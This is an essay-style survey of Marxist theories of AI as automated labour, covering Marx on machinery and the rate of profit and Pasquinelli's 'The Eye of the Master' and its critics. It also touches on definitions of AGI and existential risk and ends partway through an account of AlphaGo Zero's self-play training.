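# Marxist theories of AI as automated labour and capital, and how they explain talk of AGI and extinction

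## What does Marx's theory of machinery say, and what do "AGI" and "existential risk" mean?

Marxist theories of artificial intelligence treat AI as a stage in the history of automation. In these theories, an AI system is a machine that firms make out of human work, own as capital, and use to direct or replace workers. The theories descend from the economic writings of Karl Marx (1818–1883), who studied the British cotton mills and engineering shops of his day. Writers who apply them to machine learning now also have to explain why AI companies raise very large sums on the prospect of "artificial general intelligence", and why some of the people who run those companies warn that such a system could wipe out humanity.

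There are three main accounts. Matteo Pasquinelli's lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025), which builds on his book *The Eye of the Master* (2023), defends a labour theory of automation, in which machines take their design from how people have already divided up the work. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that AI may become an infrastructure as general as railways or electricity, and that capital might one day run on it with hardly any people. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces AI systems to the minerals, energy, data and low-paid work that go into them.

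Crawford draws on Marx but does not present her work as Marxist theory. She told TIME that AI systems work only "by extracting vast amounts of data, human labor, and natural resources", and on her website she lists history, politics, labor and the environment, but not Marx, as the contexts of her research. In *Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018), she and the researcher Vladan Joler mapped everything behind one Amazon Echo, a voice-operated speaker. They describe the map's basic element as "a variation of Marx's triangle of production", which links labour power, the means of production and the product, and they credit the media theorist Christian Fuchs for the way they use it.

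### Labour power, surplus value and the machine

Marx's economics starts from the wage. A worker sells an employer labour power, the capacity to work for a given time, and the wage covers roughly what it costs the worker to live and return to work the next day. In exchange, the employer gets the work itself, and Marx holds that a day's work normally adds more value to the product than the worker is paid for it. He calls the difference surplus value, which he considers the source of profit. He measures a product's value by the labour time a society ordinarily needs to produce it. Most economists today reject that measure, and much of what follows depends on it.

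In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx gives the example of 66 labourers whose combined wages are 15 shillings an hour. They spend half of each hour producing value equal to their wages and the other half working for the employer. In an hour they add 30 shillings of value and receive 15, and the employer keeps the other 15 as surplus value.

The employer also has to buy machines, buildings and materials. Marx calls the money spent on these constant capital (c), because its value reappears in the product unchanged, and the money spent on wages variable capital (v), because it comes back as a larger sum. The ratio of c to v, called the organic composition of capital, rises as machines replace workers.

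In Marx's theory, a machine passes its own value on to what it produces but adds no new value. A loom is the product of past work, which Marx calls "dead labour" to distinguish it from the "living labour" of the person who runs it. If the loom costs £1,000 and lasts ten years, it transfers £100 of value a year to the cloth. Marx writes that a machine never adds more value than it loses, on average, by wear and tear, and that anything more it does is free, like the action of wind or water. A faster loom makes more cloth in the same hours of work, so each yard contains less value. Writers on AI dispute whether a machine that could do everything a worker does would still add no new value.

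Employers still have good reason to buy machines. Suppose workers need five hours of a ten-hour day to produce the equivalent of their wages. If machinery makes food and clothing cheap enough to reduce that to four hours, employers in general gain an extra hour of surplus labour without lengthening the day. Marx calls this relative surplus value. A single firm has a more immediate motive, the extra profit it makes while its costs are lower than its rivals'.

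Marx adds that an employer adopts a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Wages pay for only part of the work, so the machine saves much more labour than those wages represent. Low wages can therefore keep a useful machine out. Marx reports that Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine, but the English did not use it because their stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. For the same reason, women rather than horses still hauled canal boats in England.

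### The rate of profit

In *Capital*, Marx uses the example of a carpet factory to show how mechanisation changes the make-up of a firm's capital. The owner employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and uses £3,000 of raw material, so half of the £6,000 total is constant capital (materials) and half is variable capital (wages). The owner then dismisses 50 workers and spends the £1,500 saved on machinery. Total capital is still £6,000, but wages are now only a quarter of it. If only living labour adds value, the same capital now extracts surplus value from half as many workers.

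In the third volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels brought out in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx turned this into a claim about capitalism as a whole. The rate of profit is surplus value divided by all the capital advanced, s/(c+v). An example with a total capital of 100 shows how it moves:

| | c | v | s | Exploitation, s/v | Rate of profit, s/(c+v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
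| After automation | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| After automation, with exploitation doubled | 80 | 20 | 40 | 200% | 40% |

Automation moves 20 units from wages to machines. Each unit of wages still yields one unit of surplus value, so surplus value and the rate of profit both halve. If employers then get twice as much surplus value from each unit of wages, through longer or more intense work or cheaper labour power, the rate of profit returns to its original level.

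Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v gives (s/v)/(c/v + 1). A rising organic composition (c/v) enlarges the denominator and lowers the rate of profit, while a rising rate of exploitation (s/v) enlarges the numerator and raises it. The fall in the rate of profit is therefore a tendency, which counter-tendencies such as rising exploitation can slow or cancel. Cheaper machinery is another counter-tendency. If the equipment and materials in the second row cost 30 instead of 80, a surplus of 20 on a capital of 50 is again 40%. Exploitation can offset the fall only up to a point, since workers cannot yield more surplus value than the total value they add. But the formula does not determine which force wins over a decade or a century, and Marxist economists still argue about it.

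### *Capital* and the "Fragment on Machines"

Writers on AI argue mostly over two of Marx's texts. One is the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*. Marx opens it with John Stuart Mill's doubt that mechanical inventions had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. He answers that the purpose of machinery under capitalism is to produce surplus value, not to lighten toil. He argues that the industrial revolution began when a mechanism took over the tool, such as a spindle or needle, from the worker's hand, and that it made little difference whether muscle, water or steam then drove it.

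Later in the chapter, Marx calls machinery the most powerful means of repressing strikes, and says one could write a history of the inventions since 1830 that served only to arm capital against workers' revolts. His best evidence comes from James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam-hammer, who told a government commission how he had responded to the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth brought in self-acting machine tools that a boy could supervise, cut the number of adult men from 1,500 to 750, and saw his profits rise considerably. Because this is the employer's own testimony, it is good evidence of motive in his firm, but a few such cases cannot show that strikes drove invention in general.

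Pasquinelli finds three nested theories of automation in this chapter of *Capital*. The broadest is that machinery serves to raise surplus value. Within that is the theory that the design of machinery follows the division of labour, and within that, the theory that machinery is a response to workers' resistance.

The other text, known as *The Fragment on Machines* (online edition, 2019), is some twenty pages from the *Grundrisse*, notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. Marx begins with the craftsman, who uses a tool with his own skill. In the factory, the skill is in the machinery, and the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. In this way, science and accumulated know-how, which Marx calls "the general productive forces of the social brain", become part of fixed capital, the machines and buildings that last through many rounds of production.

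The argument then goes further than *Capital* does. As industry develops, the output of useful things comes to depend less on hours worked and more on the state of science and technology. The worker "steps to the side of the production process" and regulates it. Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it continues to measure wealth in labour time while reducing the labour time that production needs. Once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, he writes, production for exchange value breaks down, and people could use the time set free for their own development. Here he uses the phrase "general intellect", in English in the original, for society's knowledge once it has become a direct force of production.

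A few pages before this passage, Marx writes that a machine increases the value of the product only because it already contains labour and because it lets workers produce their own keep in less time. He is therefore not forecasting that machines will create value by themselves. He expects wealth, in the sense of useful things, to diverge from value, in the sense of labour time. He also denies that machinery must belong to capital, writing that it "does not lose its use value as soon as it ceases to be capital".

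Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these pages. *Marx against Marx* (Spence, 2019) argues that their main theme is fixed capital and that the general intellect is secondary to it, and finds the text narrow and out of step with the rest of Marx's thought. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli, 2019) connects the phrase with the "March of Intellect", the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s. The *London Magazine* was already writing of the "general intellect of the country" in 1828. Italian Marxists of the 1990s extended the term to knowledge that exists in people's communication and never enters a machine. The idea appeals to writers on AI because a model that a company trains on much of the written record looks very like social knowledge turned into private machinery. Marx drew his conclusion from locomotives and spinning mules, however, and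 the resemblance does not settle whether it also follows for AI.

### How developers make a current model

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or "weights". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers first collect, filter and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. Developers then pre-train the network on these examples. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and when the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples, so nobody writes the rules the network uses to answer a question. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions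 of dollars.

The result, a "base model", has learned a great deal but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples of good work in a given field. They also use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In one version, people judge the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In another, which developers use for mathematics and programming, the reward depends on whether the answer passes a check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Some models learn from the output of a stronger model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from giving models more computing time to reason through a problem, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger.

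In Marx's terms, the text used for pre-training is dead labour, though most of the people who wrote it were not working for an AI company. Data workers and the people who judge answers supply living labour, and the chips are constant capital. Training against a check is harder to classify, because people usually set the problems and design the checks, but the model can reach a correct answer by a method no one has shown it.

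### AGI and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work, but there is no generally accepted definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

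The term "AGI" dates from 1997, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Crawford co-founded and that is critical of the industry. It originally distinguished general AI from "expert systems", programs that followed hand-written rules in one narrow field. Companies revived the term in the 2010s. The institute also cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is achieved when AI can generate $100 billion in profits.

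These definitions set different tests, since a system might be cleverer than any person and earn little, or earn $100 billion and still be unable to do large parts of human work. The charter's definition matters most to Marxist writers, because a machine that outperforms people at most paid work would be a near-universal substitute for labour power. That definition fits their theory well, but it is weaker evidence about why researchers pursue AGI, since work is also a convenient measure of ability.

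Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but the term also covers outcomes that people survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. These differ from other disasters because they are permanent. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if humanity eventually recovered. Mass unemployment, however long it lasted, would not count either unless it permanently closed off a better future.

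## Is AI designed by copying the division of labour?

Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master* (2023) is a history of computing that begins with a Hindu fire ritual and ends with large language models. Pasquinelli traces AI to "the intelligence of labour and social relations", the know-how people show when they work together, whereas many engineers describe it as an attempt to reproduce how the mind or brain works. The title refers to the factory owner who once watched over his workers in person.

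His argument starts with people dividing a job into tasks. Once each task is simple enough for a single tool, an engineer can join the tools together and drive them with one engine, so the division of labour suggests the design of a machine. It also lets the employer measure each task and pay only for the skill that task needs. Later, the instruments that employers and scientists use to measure people also become machines.

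Much of this comes from Charles Babbage (1791–1871), an English mathematician who designed calculating machines and wrote a popular manual on factories, *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Adam Smith had already suggested in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the division of labour led to the invention of labour-saving machines. Pasquinelli sets this labour theory of automation against the belief that inventions come from scientific theory or lone genius. The theory is also political, because if a machine copies the way a workshop cooperates, the workers have some claim to have invented it. In *Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, Levant contrasts Pasquinelli with James Steinhoff, who argues that the purpose of AI is to control workers and extract surplus value. Levant writes that Pasquinelli does not dispute this but traces the machine's origin to the workers'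 own knowledge.

On a weak reading, the theory is only that machines do things people used to do, which hardly anyone would deny. On a strong reading, it is that a machine's internal design follows the way people had divided the work. Not every machine is designed this way. A sewing machine, for example, locks two threads together, whereas a tailor sews with one. Pasquinelli intends the strong reading, since he says in his lecture *Vectors for Workers* that the division of labour "shapes the inner design of technology". We therefore have to judge his historical cases against that claim.

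### The Babbage principle

Suppose a job takes ten hours and a skilled worker earns 60 an hour. If that worker does all of it, the job costs 600. But if only two of the ten hours need the skill, the employer can give the other eight to someone who earns 15 an hour, and the cost falls to 2 × 60 + 8 × 15 = 240. Nobody works any faster. The employer saves 360, or 60%, entirely by no longer paying a skilled wage for unskilled work.

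Babbage's example was needle-making. He argued that a man who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else would do for sixpence a day, a sixteenth to a twentieth as much. He applied the same reasoning to mental work, and thought it wasteful to employ an accomplished mathematician to do the simplest arithmetic.

The American Marxist Harry Braverman named this the Babbage principle in 1974. Pasquinelli thinks it matters because dividing a job is also a way of measuring it. The employer learns what each part costs, and the workforce falls into ranks by skill. He concludes that a machine built on such a division inherits both the measurements and the ranking.

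However, the Babbage principle can explain how a machine became possible without explaining why anyone paid for it. In the same example, a machine that could do the eight easy hours would save 480 in skilled wages before the employer divides the job, but only 120 afterwards. Dividing the work makes a machine easier to design, but cheap labour makes it harder to justify buying one, as it did with Marx's English stone-breakers.

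### Human computers and the Difference Engine

In 1791 the French revolutionary government, which was introducing the metric system, decided that a right angle should have 100 degrees instead of 90. This required a huge set of new mathematical tables, and the government gave the work to the mathematician Gaspard de Prony. Inspired by Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, de Prony organised his staff in three tiers. A few mathematicians at the top chose the formulas. Below them, algebraists turned the formulas into simple operations and starting numbers. The largest group, which at times included unemployed hairdressers, only added and subtracted.

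Addition and subtraction were enough because of the "method of differences", which is easiest to see with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. To find the next square without multiplying, a clerk adds 2 to the last gap, which makes 11, and adds 11 to 25, which makes 36. Logarithms do not follow such a pattern exactly, but a formula that does can approximate them very closely over a short range.

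Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of de Prony's bottom tier. In a chapter on "the division of mental labour" in his 1832 book, he pictured the columns of a table as clocks, each of which passed its reading on to the next. In the machine, rotating cylinders did this job. When the Astronomical Society gave Babbage a gold medal in 1823, its speaker, Henry Colebrooke, said the invention put an engine in place of "the computer", which then meant a person. Babbage had a hand-driven prototype working by about 1833 but never completed the engine.

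This is Pasquinelli's best-documented case. Babbage discussed de Prony's workforce and his own machine together, and the machine performs the same operations as the clerks. But Babbage published his account nine years after the medal, and its opening describes the book as one of the consequences of the calculating engine. Pasquinelli quotes that sentence as confirmation that the division of labour gave rise to automatic computing, although it puts the engine first and the study of factories afterwards. He suspects Babbage of mythologising himself and asks whether unruly workers had in fact prompted the whole project, but he offers no document that answers the question.

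The workforce and the machine may also both follow from the method of differences, without either being a copy of the other. The method reduces a table to additions, which is why both hairdressers and gears could do the work. Pasquinelli's first chapter offers a reply by arguing that mathematical procedures themselves grew out of practical work and that "labour is the first algorithm". But if every procedure counts as labour, no machine could be evidence against the theory.

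He also treats the clocks as a case of a measuring instrument turning into a machine, because factories used clocks to time their workers. The only evidence for this is a resemblance, since nothing in the story connects Babbage's dials with that practice. Babbage needed wheels that could count, and clockwork was a familiar way to make them do so.

### Hayek's theory of the mind

The second half of the book deals with neural networks. Pasquinelli gives them a separate history from programs with hand-written rules, which he traces back to Babbage. He gives Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), the Austrian economist and defender of free markets, a large part in that separate history. Hayek's book *The Sensory Order* (1952) describes the brain as a network of connections that sorts what the senses receive into classes. Events belong to the same class if they produce the same effect. Hayek imagined a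 telephone exchange in which several wires ring one bell, so all the signals that ring it count as the same kind. This approach, in which knowledge lies in the pattern of connections, is called connectionism.

There is good evidence that Hayek influenced early AI. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the first neural network that could learn, wrote in 1958 that the work of "Hebb and Hayek" was the most suggestive for his own. (Donald Hebb was a psychologist who proposed that connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells fire together.) But Pasquinelli also claims that the competitive market gave Hayek's network its form. His evidence is only a remark Hayek published in 1977, 25 years after the book, that he had liked to compare the flow of nerve impulses to a stock of capital.

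Pasquinelli's own dates suggest that the idea moved from neurology to economics. In 1920 Hayek worked in the Zurich laboratory of Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist who held that mental functions are spread across the whole brain. Hayek published his argument that economic knowledge is spread across too many people for any planner to collect in 1945, and Pasquinelli himself says that he took this idea from neurology. Ideas could have travelled in both directions, but this order makes the case for the market as the model for neural networks much weaker. A market is also a system of exchange, not a division of tasks inside a workplace. The chapter's evidence concerns brains and prices, but it closes by calling neural networks an extension of "abstract labour", Marx's term for labour that employers treat as interchangeable and measure in hours.

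The comparison of Hayek with Marx is more persuasive. Both saw that people can coordinate their work without anyone understanding the whole. Marx thought employers could capture this cooperation in machinery, while Hayek thought no apparatus could capture the knowledge in a market. Pasquinelli believes data centres that track the behaviour of millions of people in real time have proved Hayek wrong. They have captured much more than Hayek expected, but recording what people do still falls short of planning an economy.

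### The perceptron and the measurement of minds

Rosenblatt was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. He first ran his network, the perceptron, as a computer simulation in 1957, and his team completed a hardware version, the Mark I, in 1960. It had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors, which fed 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. Each output unit multiplied every incoming signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. The machine therefore had 4,096 adjustable weights (512 × 8).

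To train it, the operators showed it an image and compared the output with the right answer. The procedure raised the weights on the active connections if a unit had wrongly stayed off, and lowered them if it had wrongly come on. The operators repeated this image by image until the mistakes stopped.

This can work because each image can be treated as a point in space. Just as two measurements fix a point on a sheet of paper, the 400 pixel values of an image fix a point in a space of 400 dimensions, where similar images lie close together. Training is a search for a flat boundary with one class of image on each side. (In the Mark I, the boundary lay in the space defined by the middle layer's 512 signals.) Sometimes no such boundary exists. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a simple perceptron cannot learn the rule "one or the other but not both". On a square with corners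 (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), that rule puts opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line can separate the two pairs. Later networks overcame this by adding layers.

Pasquinelli argues that Rosenblatt took this geometry from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of abilities and personality. He regards psychometrics, with some reason, as a way of measuring workers. In 1919 the American psychologist Lewis Terman assigned people with an IQ of 75 or below to unskilled labour, and those from 75 to 85 mainly to semi-skilled work. Rosenblatt trained in psychometrics. In 1953 he gave 200 Cornell students a questionnaire about their childhoods, turned each student's answers into a row of numbers, and looked for clusters of similar personalities, building a special computer for the analysis. According to Pasquinelli, Rosenblatt then treated the pixels of an image as he had treated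 the answers to a questionnaire.

The questionnaire and the special computer are documented, and Pasquinelli credits the historian Jonathan Penn with finding the link to Rosenblatt's doctoral methods. Pasquinelli infers the step from questionnaires to images, writing that Rosenblatt "probably" noticed the likeness towards the end of his doctorate. The people Pasquinelli lists from the credits in Rosenblatt's 1961 book are brain theorists, cyberneticians, Gestalt psychologists and Hayek, none of them psychometricians. In the same book Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". But people do not always know or acknowledge where their ideas come from, and statistics was so common in psychology by 1955 that Rosenblatt may not have thought it worth crediting. He plausibly drew on psychometrics as well as on ideas about the brain.

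The perceptron is also a poor fit for the claim that measuring a task prepares the way for automating it, because Rosenblatt's questionnaire measured personality, while his machine recognised shapes. The book also doesn't describe a division of labour that the perceptron copied. The US Navy paid for the project because it wanted machines to recognise targets in photographs, radar and sonar, work that people did. This explains why the Navy funded the project, but to explain the design, one would have to show that Rosenblatt studied how the Navy's analysts divided their work and arranged his network accordingly. Gamonal (2026), in a review titled *The Eye of the Master* for the *International Labour Review*, argues that the development of weapons deserves as much weight as the division of labour, and the perceptron is a good example in support of that argument.

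In *The Social Dialectics of AI*, Omodeo, a colleague of Pasquinelli's in Venice, considers this chapter the high point of Pasquinelli's book. He concludes from it that psychometrics gave AI a kind of original sin, because it reduced the mind to measurable skills and sorted people by social norms. But a mathematical method can be used for purposes other than its first one, and the same geometry can group students or ships. Researchers can test directly whether a present-day system discriminates against anyone, which depends on its data and on what its owners do with it.

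### The automation of automation

Pasquinelli's last case is the foundation model, a large model trained on a very broad collection of data and then used for many tasks. In the book's conclusion, also published as *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), he compares it with an industrial machine. A loom performs a limited set of operations, which somebody had to analyse before building it. A single foundation model can translate, answer questions and describe pictures, and nobody has to analyse each of these jobs in advance because training finds the patterns in the data. Training thus does what a machine's designer used to do, and Pasquinelli calls the result "the automation of automation".

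This is a real change, but it also alters what the theory says. Babbage copied a sequence of tasks. The text that goes into a language model consists mostly of finished products, and a translated novel does not record how the translator, the editor and the proofreader shared the work. The model learns from what labour has produced, and may learn nothing about how people divided it. This supports the labour-imitation view, that machine learning reproduces patterns of human work and behaviour. It gives less support to the narrower claim that AI takes its design from an existing division of labour. (Systems that learn by self-play, with no human examples, are a harder case for both.)

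Engineers also still choose how to arrange and train the network. Pasquinelli acknowledges this when he writes about Rosenblatt, who treated guessing a good arrangement as a craft and the training procedure as a separate problem. Human work supplies much of what ends up in the weights, but that alone doesn't show that this work determined the design of the system around them.

Pasquinelli also argues that AI has replaced the "masters" before the "servants", terms from a 1947 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The masters wrote an early computer's instructions, and the servants fed it cards. Turing expected machines to take over from both, and from the masters as soon as any of their techniques became "stereotyped". Pasquinelli points to platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, where software does the work of a manager and the number of insecure jobs grows. This is a fair description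 of those platforms, but in the book he goes further and says that AI will always need workers to supply data and maintenance. That is a forecast, and the history of the Difference Engine and the perceptron does not establish it.

### Kohlbry's criticism and Pasquinelli's reply

In a review of *The Eye of the Master* (2024) in *Critical Inquiry*, Marc Kohlbry says that the book changes its subject halfway through. The first part deals with labour and machinery in industrial Britain. The second covers the history of ideas about brains, perception and markets, where one would expect it to show how particular workplaces served as patterns for modern AI. Kohlbry finds the chapter on the perceptron interesting but says that it does "not concretely explain" how relations between workers and employers drive the development of AI. Kohlbry names Kate Crawford and Lilly Irani as writers who have shown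 algorithmic technology and the management of workers developing together, and adds that the book's method is not intended to raise the voices of the people these technologies have harmed.

Pasquinelli replied the following month in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*. Angry about the remark on missing voices, he answered that the book is a history of the link between labour and technology and was never meant to include interviews with workers. He attributed the disagreement to a split among Marxists. Some, including, in his view, Kohlbry, explain social forms starting from money and the commodity, while he starts from cooperation at work. He thinks the two approaches belong together.

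The reply is convincing about interviews, since a historian can trace the origin of a machine without them. It does not answer the other criticism, because Kohlbry had asked how relations at work shaped the design of neural networks, and Pasquinelli restates the theory without adding evidence from a workplace. Marziali has a similar reservation in a mostly favourable review, also titled *The Eye of the Master* (2025), writing that the book leaves out everyday practices and that it would be worth seeing whether the theory still holds once they are considered.

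In the early 1960s the Italian Marxist Romano Alquati did research with workers at Olivetti's computer factory. In the later lecture, Pasquinelli recounts Alquati's finding that workers constantly produce information through small decisions and measurements, and that management collects it to control production. This is evidence that employers gathered workers' knowledge in a factory that made computers, but not that the design of the computers was based on that knowledge.

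### Four theories of automation

Pasquinelli gave *Vectors for Workers* as his Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture in London in November 2025 and published it in March 2026. In it he treats the labour theory as one of four theories and applies each to AI. He finds three of them nested in Part IV of *Capital*, which includes the chapter on machinery. The fourth concerns measurement.

| Theory | What explains automation | What he applies it to in AI |
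|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Social conflict, including workers' resistance | Microwork |
| Labour | The existing division of tasks | Patterns of collective behaviour |
| Metric | The ways in which people measure work | Psychometrics |
| Value | Capital's pursuit of surplus value | Eigencapital |

The metric theory describes a cycle in which dividing work makes it measurable, regular measurement produces new standards, those standards influence the design of machines, and the new machines bring further standards. Workers can affect the outcome at any stage by resisting how employers measure them.

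Pasquinelli wants to join the four theories into a single "organic" one, which he says does not yet exist. They are compatible, largely because they answer different questions. The conflict and value theories mostly explain when firms automate and which machines they choose, while the labour and metric theories try to explain the machines' internal design. One of his examples is Andreas Malm's history of steam power, in which British mill owners preferred coal to water because steam let them build near towns and impose regular hours. If Malm is right, this explains why steam replaced water power, but not why the steam engine has a piston. Likewise, evidence that employers use AI to weaken unions would not explain where neural networks got their form.

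### Microwork, tokens and "eigencapital"

Microwork is small, repetitive online work that platforms hand out by the piece. The prototype is Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers helped label ImageNet, the image collection on which the neural network AlexNet won a well-known 2012 contest. Pasquinelli extends the word to all new kinds of online work, and then to what AI models do. He says AI companies extract "microtasks" from people and sell automated microtasks back to them. He adds that workers now have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay to have their own work automated.

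Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and companies charge by the token. Pasquinelli therefore sees tokens as the Babbage principle on a planetary scale, a way of dividing mental work and pricing the pieces. The comparison is partly right, because companies charge more per token for stronger models, and a customer who sends easy work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one is doing what Babbage advised. But a token count measures the length of a text, not how long a person would have needed to write it. A difficult proof and a page of small talk may both come to a thousand tokens.

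Pasquinelli calls the form that value takes in AI "eigencapital". The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy use the word for a numerical profile that sums up a person's position and serves as a resource for that person. (In mathematics, an eigenvector is a direction that a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning, and analysts use eigenvectors to summarise large tables of data.) Pasquinelli applies the word to a whole model and defines it as the ratio of the model's parameters, or weights, to the size of its dataset. He calls this ratio an index of the transformation of living labour into dead labour, and says it concerns the calculation of relative surplus value.

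The ratio of parameters to training tokens cannot serve as an index of stored labour, because it falls when developers train a model of the same size on more text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens has a ratio of 0.05. Training a model of the same size on five times as much text, or 10 trillion tokens, lowers the ratio to 0.01. Inverting the ratio would fix the direction, but tokens would still be a poor unit of labour because they take different amounts of time to write. A token from a novel may have taken its author hours, while one from a chat took a moment and one generated by another model took no writer's time.

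Surplus value is even harder to measure, because the calculation requires both the value workers add and the wages they receive. Parameter and token counts include neither figure, so two companies with the same ratio could have different wage bills and profits. Measuring what Pasquinelli wants would require the hours and pay of the people who make the chips, prepare the data and build the model, and the hours of work that the model saves its users. The lecture does not calculate the ratio for any actual system. Engineers use the relation between parameters and data for a different purpose, which is to decide how to spend a training budget.

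### Likeness and cause

In his reply to Kohlbry, Pasquinelli warned against inferring causes from similarity. He gave three examples: Franz Borkenau, who derived the mechanical world-view of early modern science from the division of labour; Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who derived Greek philosophy from the first coins; and Seb Franklin, who finds the form of value in digital information. He wrote that such analogies are common at the start of a hypothesis but that a thesis should not rest on them. He recalled the Marxist economist Henryk Grossmann's objection to Borkenau, that one has to show how economic life and technology actually connect labour with science.

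In the lecture, Pasquinelli says that there is "a structural isomorphism between labour, automation, and commodity form", which is the kind of statement he had criticised. An isomorphism pairs each part of one structure with a part of another and preserves the relations between the parts. The Difference Engine and de Prony's bottom tier come fairly close to this, since each addition by a clerk corresponds to the turn of a wheel. Pasquinelli does not say which parts of labour, automation and the commodity correspond. He argues instead that AI models can encode relations of any kind, and that all knowledge is "a division of labour at large, a configuration of relations". This definition is so wide that it would count any set of relations as a division of labour, including a star map.

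The claim is also hard to reconcile with his account of neural networks. In the book he explains that a network that recognises apples is not isomorphic to an apple, because none of its parts resembles one and the answer comes from the behaviour of the whole network. A network could likewise reproduce the results of someone's work without resembling the steps that person took.

Even an exact match between the machine and the division of labour would not show what caused it. The designers might have copied the work, managers might have reorganised the work to suit the machine, or the machine and the work might follow the same mathematics. Only records of how people designed the machine can show which explanation is right, and among Pasquinelli's cases, Babbage's 1832 chapter comes closest to such a record. There may be better records for the parts of present-day AI outside the neural network.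 Some developers have one model plan a job, several others carry out the parts and another check the results. These developers are copying an office, and their design documents can show whether they meant to.

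## Does superhuman self-play refute the view that machine learning imitates labour?

The view that machine learning imitates labour fits a translation model trained on books by human translators, but it seems not to fit a program that learns a board game by playing millions of games against itself. Whether such a program refutes the view depends on which of three claims is meant. The claim about origins is that the designs of AI systems came from the way people organised work. The claim about content is that what a model learns comes from human work. The claim about limits is that a model therefore cannot go beyond human work, or cannot do without new human work.

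Either of these claims can be true without the other. An engineer could base a machine's design on a pin factory, and the machine could still discover things no worker ever knew. A design that owes nothing to factories could also be used to copy workers exactly.

Pasquinelli asserts the claim about origins throughout his work, with good evidence for Babbage's Difference Engine and thin evidence for neural networks. He asserts the claim about content in very general terms. In the conclusion of *The Eye of the Master*, he writes that industrial machines and statistical models both rest on "the imitation of an external configuration of space, time, relations, and operations", and that this is as true of any machine-learning algorithm today as it was of the perceptron. He makes half of the claim about limits in *Vectors for Workers*, where he says that AI models "have to be fed continuously with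 fresh data" and that no form of automation is ever independent of living labour. He does not say that a model can never outdo the people it learned from. Neither text discusses self-play, although its best-known examples were six years old when *The Eye of the Master* came out.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for programming Go. Programs had to learn the game from records of human games or from self-play.

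AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, learned from both human games and self-play. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), researchers trained early versions to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had the program play against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. The labour-imitation view can explain much of AlphaGo's success, since the program started from stored human skill.

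DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which had the rules of Go but no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The loop begins with a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a score for the position, where +1 means a win and −1 means a loss. The network's weights are random at the start, so its first outputs are worthless.

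Before each move, the program looks ahead by running 1,600 short simulations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows one line of play, choosing the move with the highest Q + U at every step. Q is the average score of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how many times the search has already tried it. If P is 0.2, the bonus is proportional to 0.2 at first and to 0.02 after nine tries. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early but soon drops them if they lead to bad positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it and the program updates the averages along the path.

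The program then chooses a move, favouring those the search tried most often. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

Each position from the game now has two lessons for the network. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20%, but the search spent 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training pushes the network's probability towards 60%. And if the network scored the position at +0.4 but the player went on to lose, training pushes that score towards −1. In symbols, training reduces

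l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's score and z the actual result, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for the search's, and the last term discourages large weights. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and the loop repeats.

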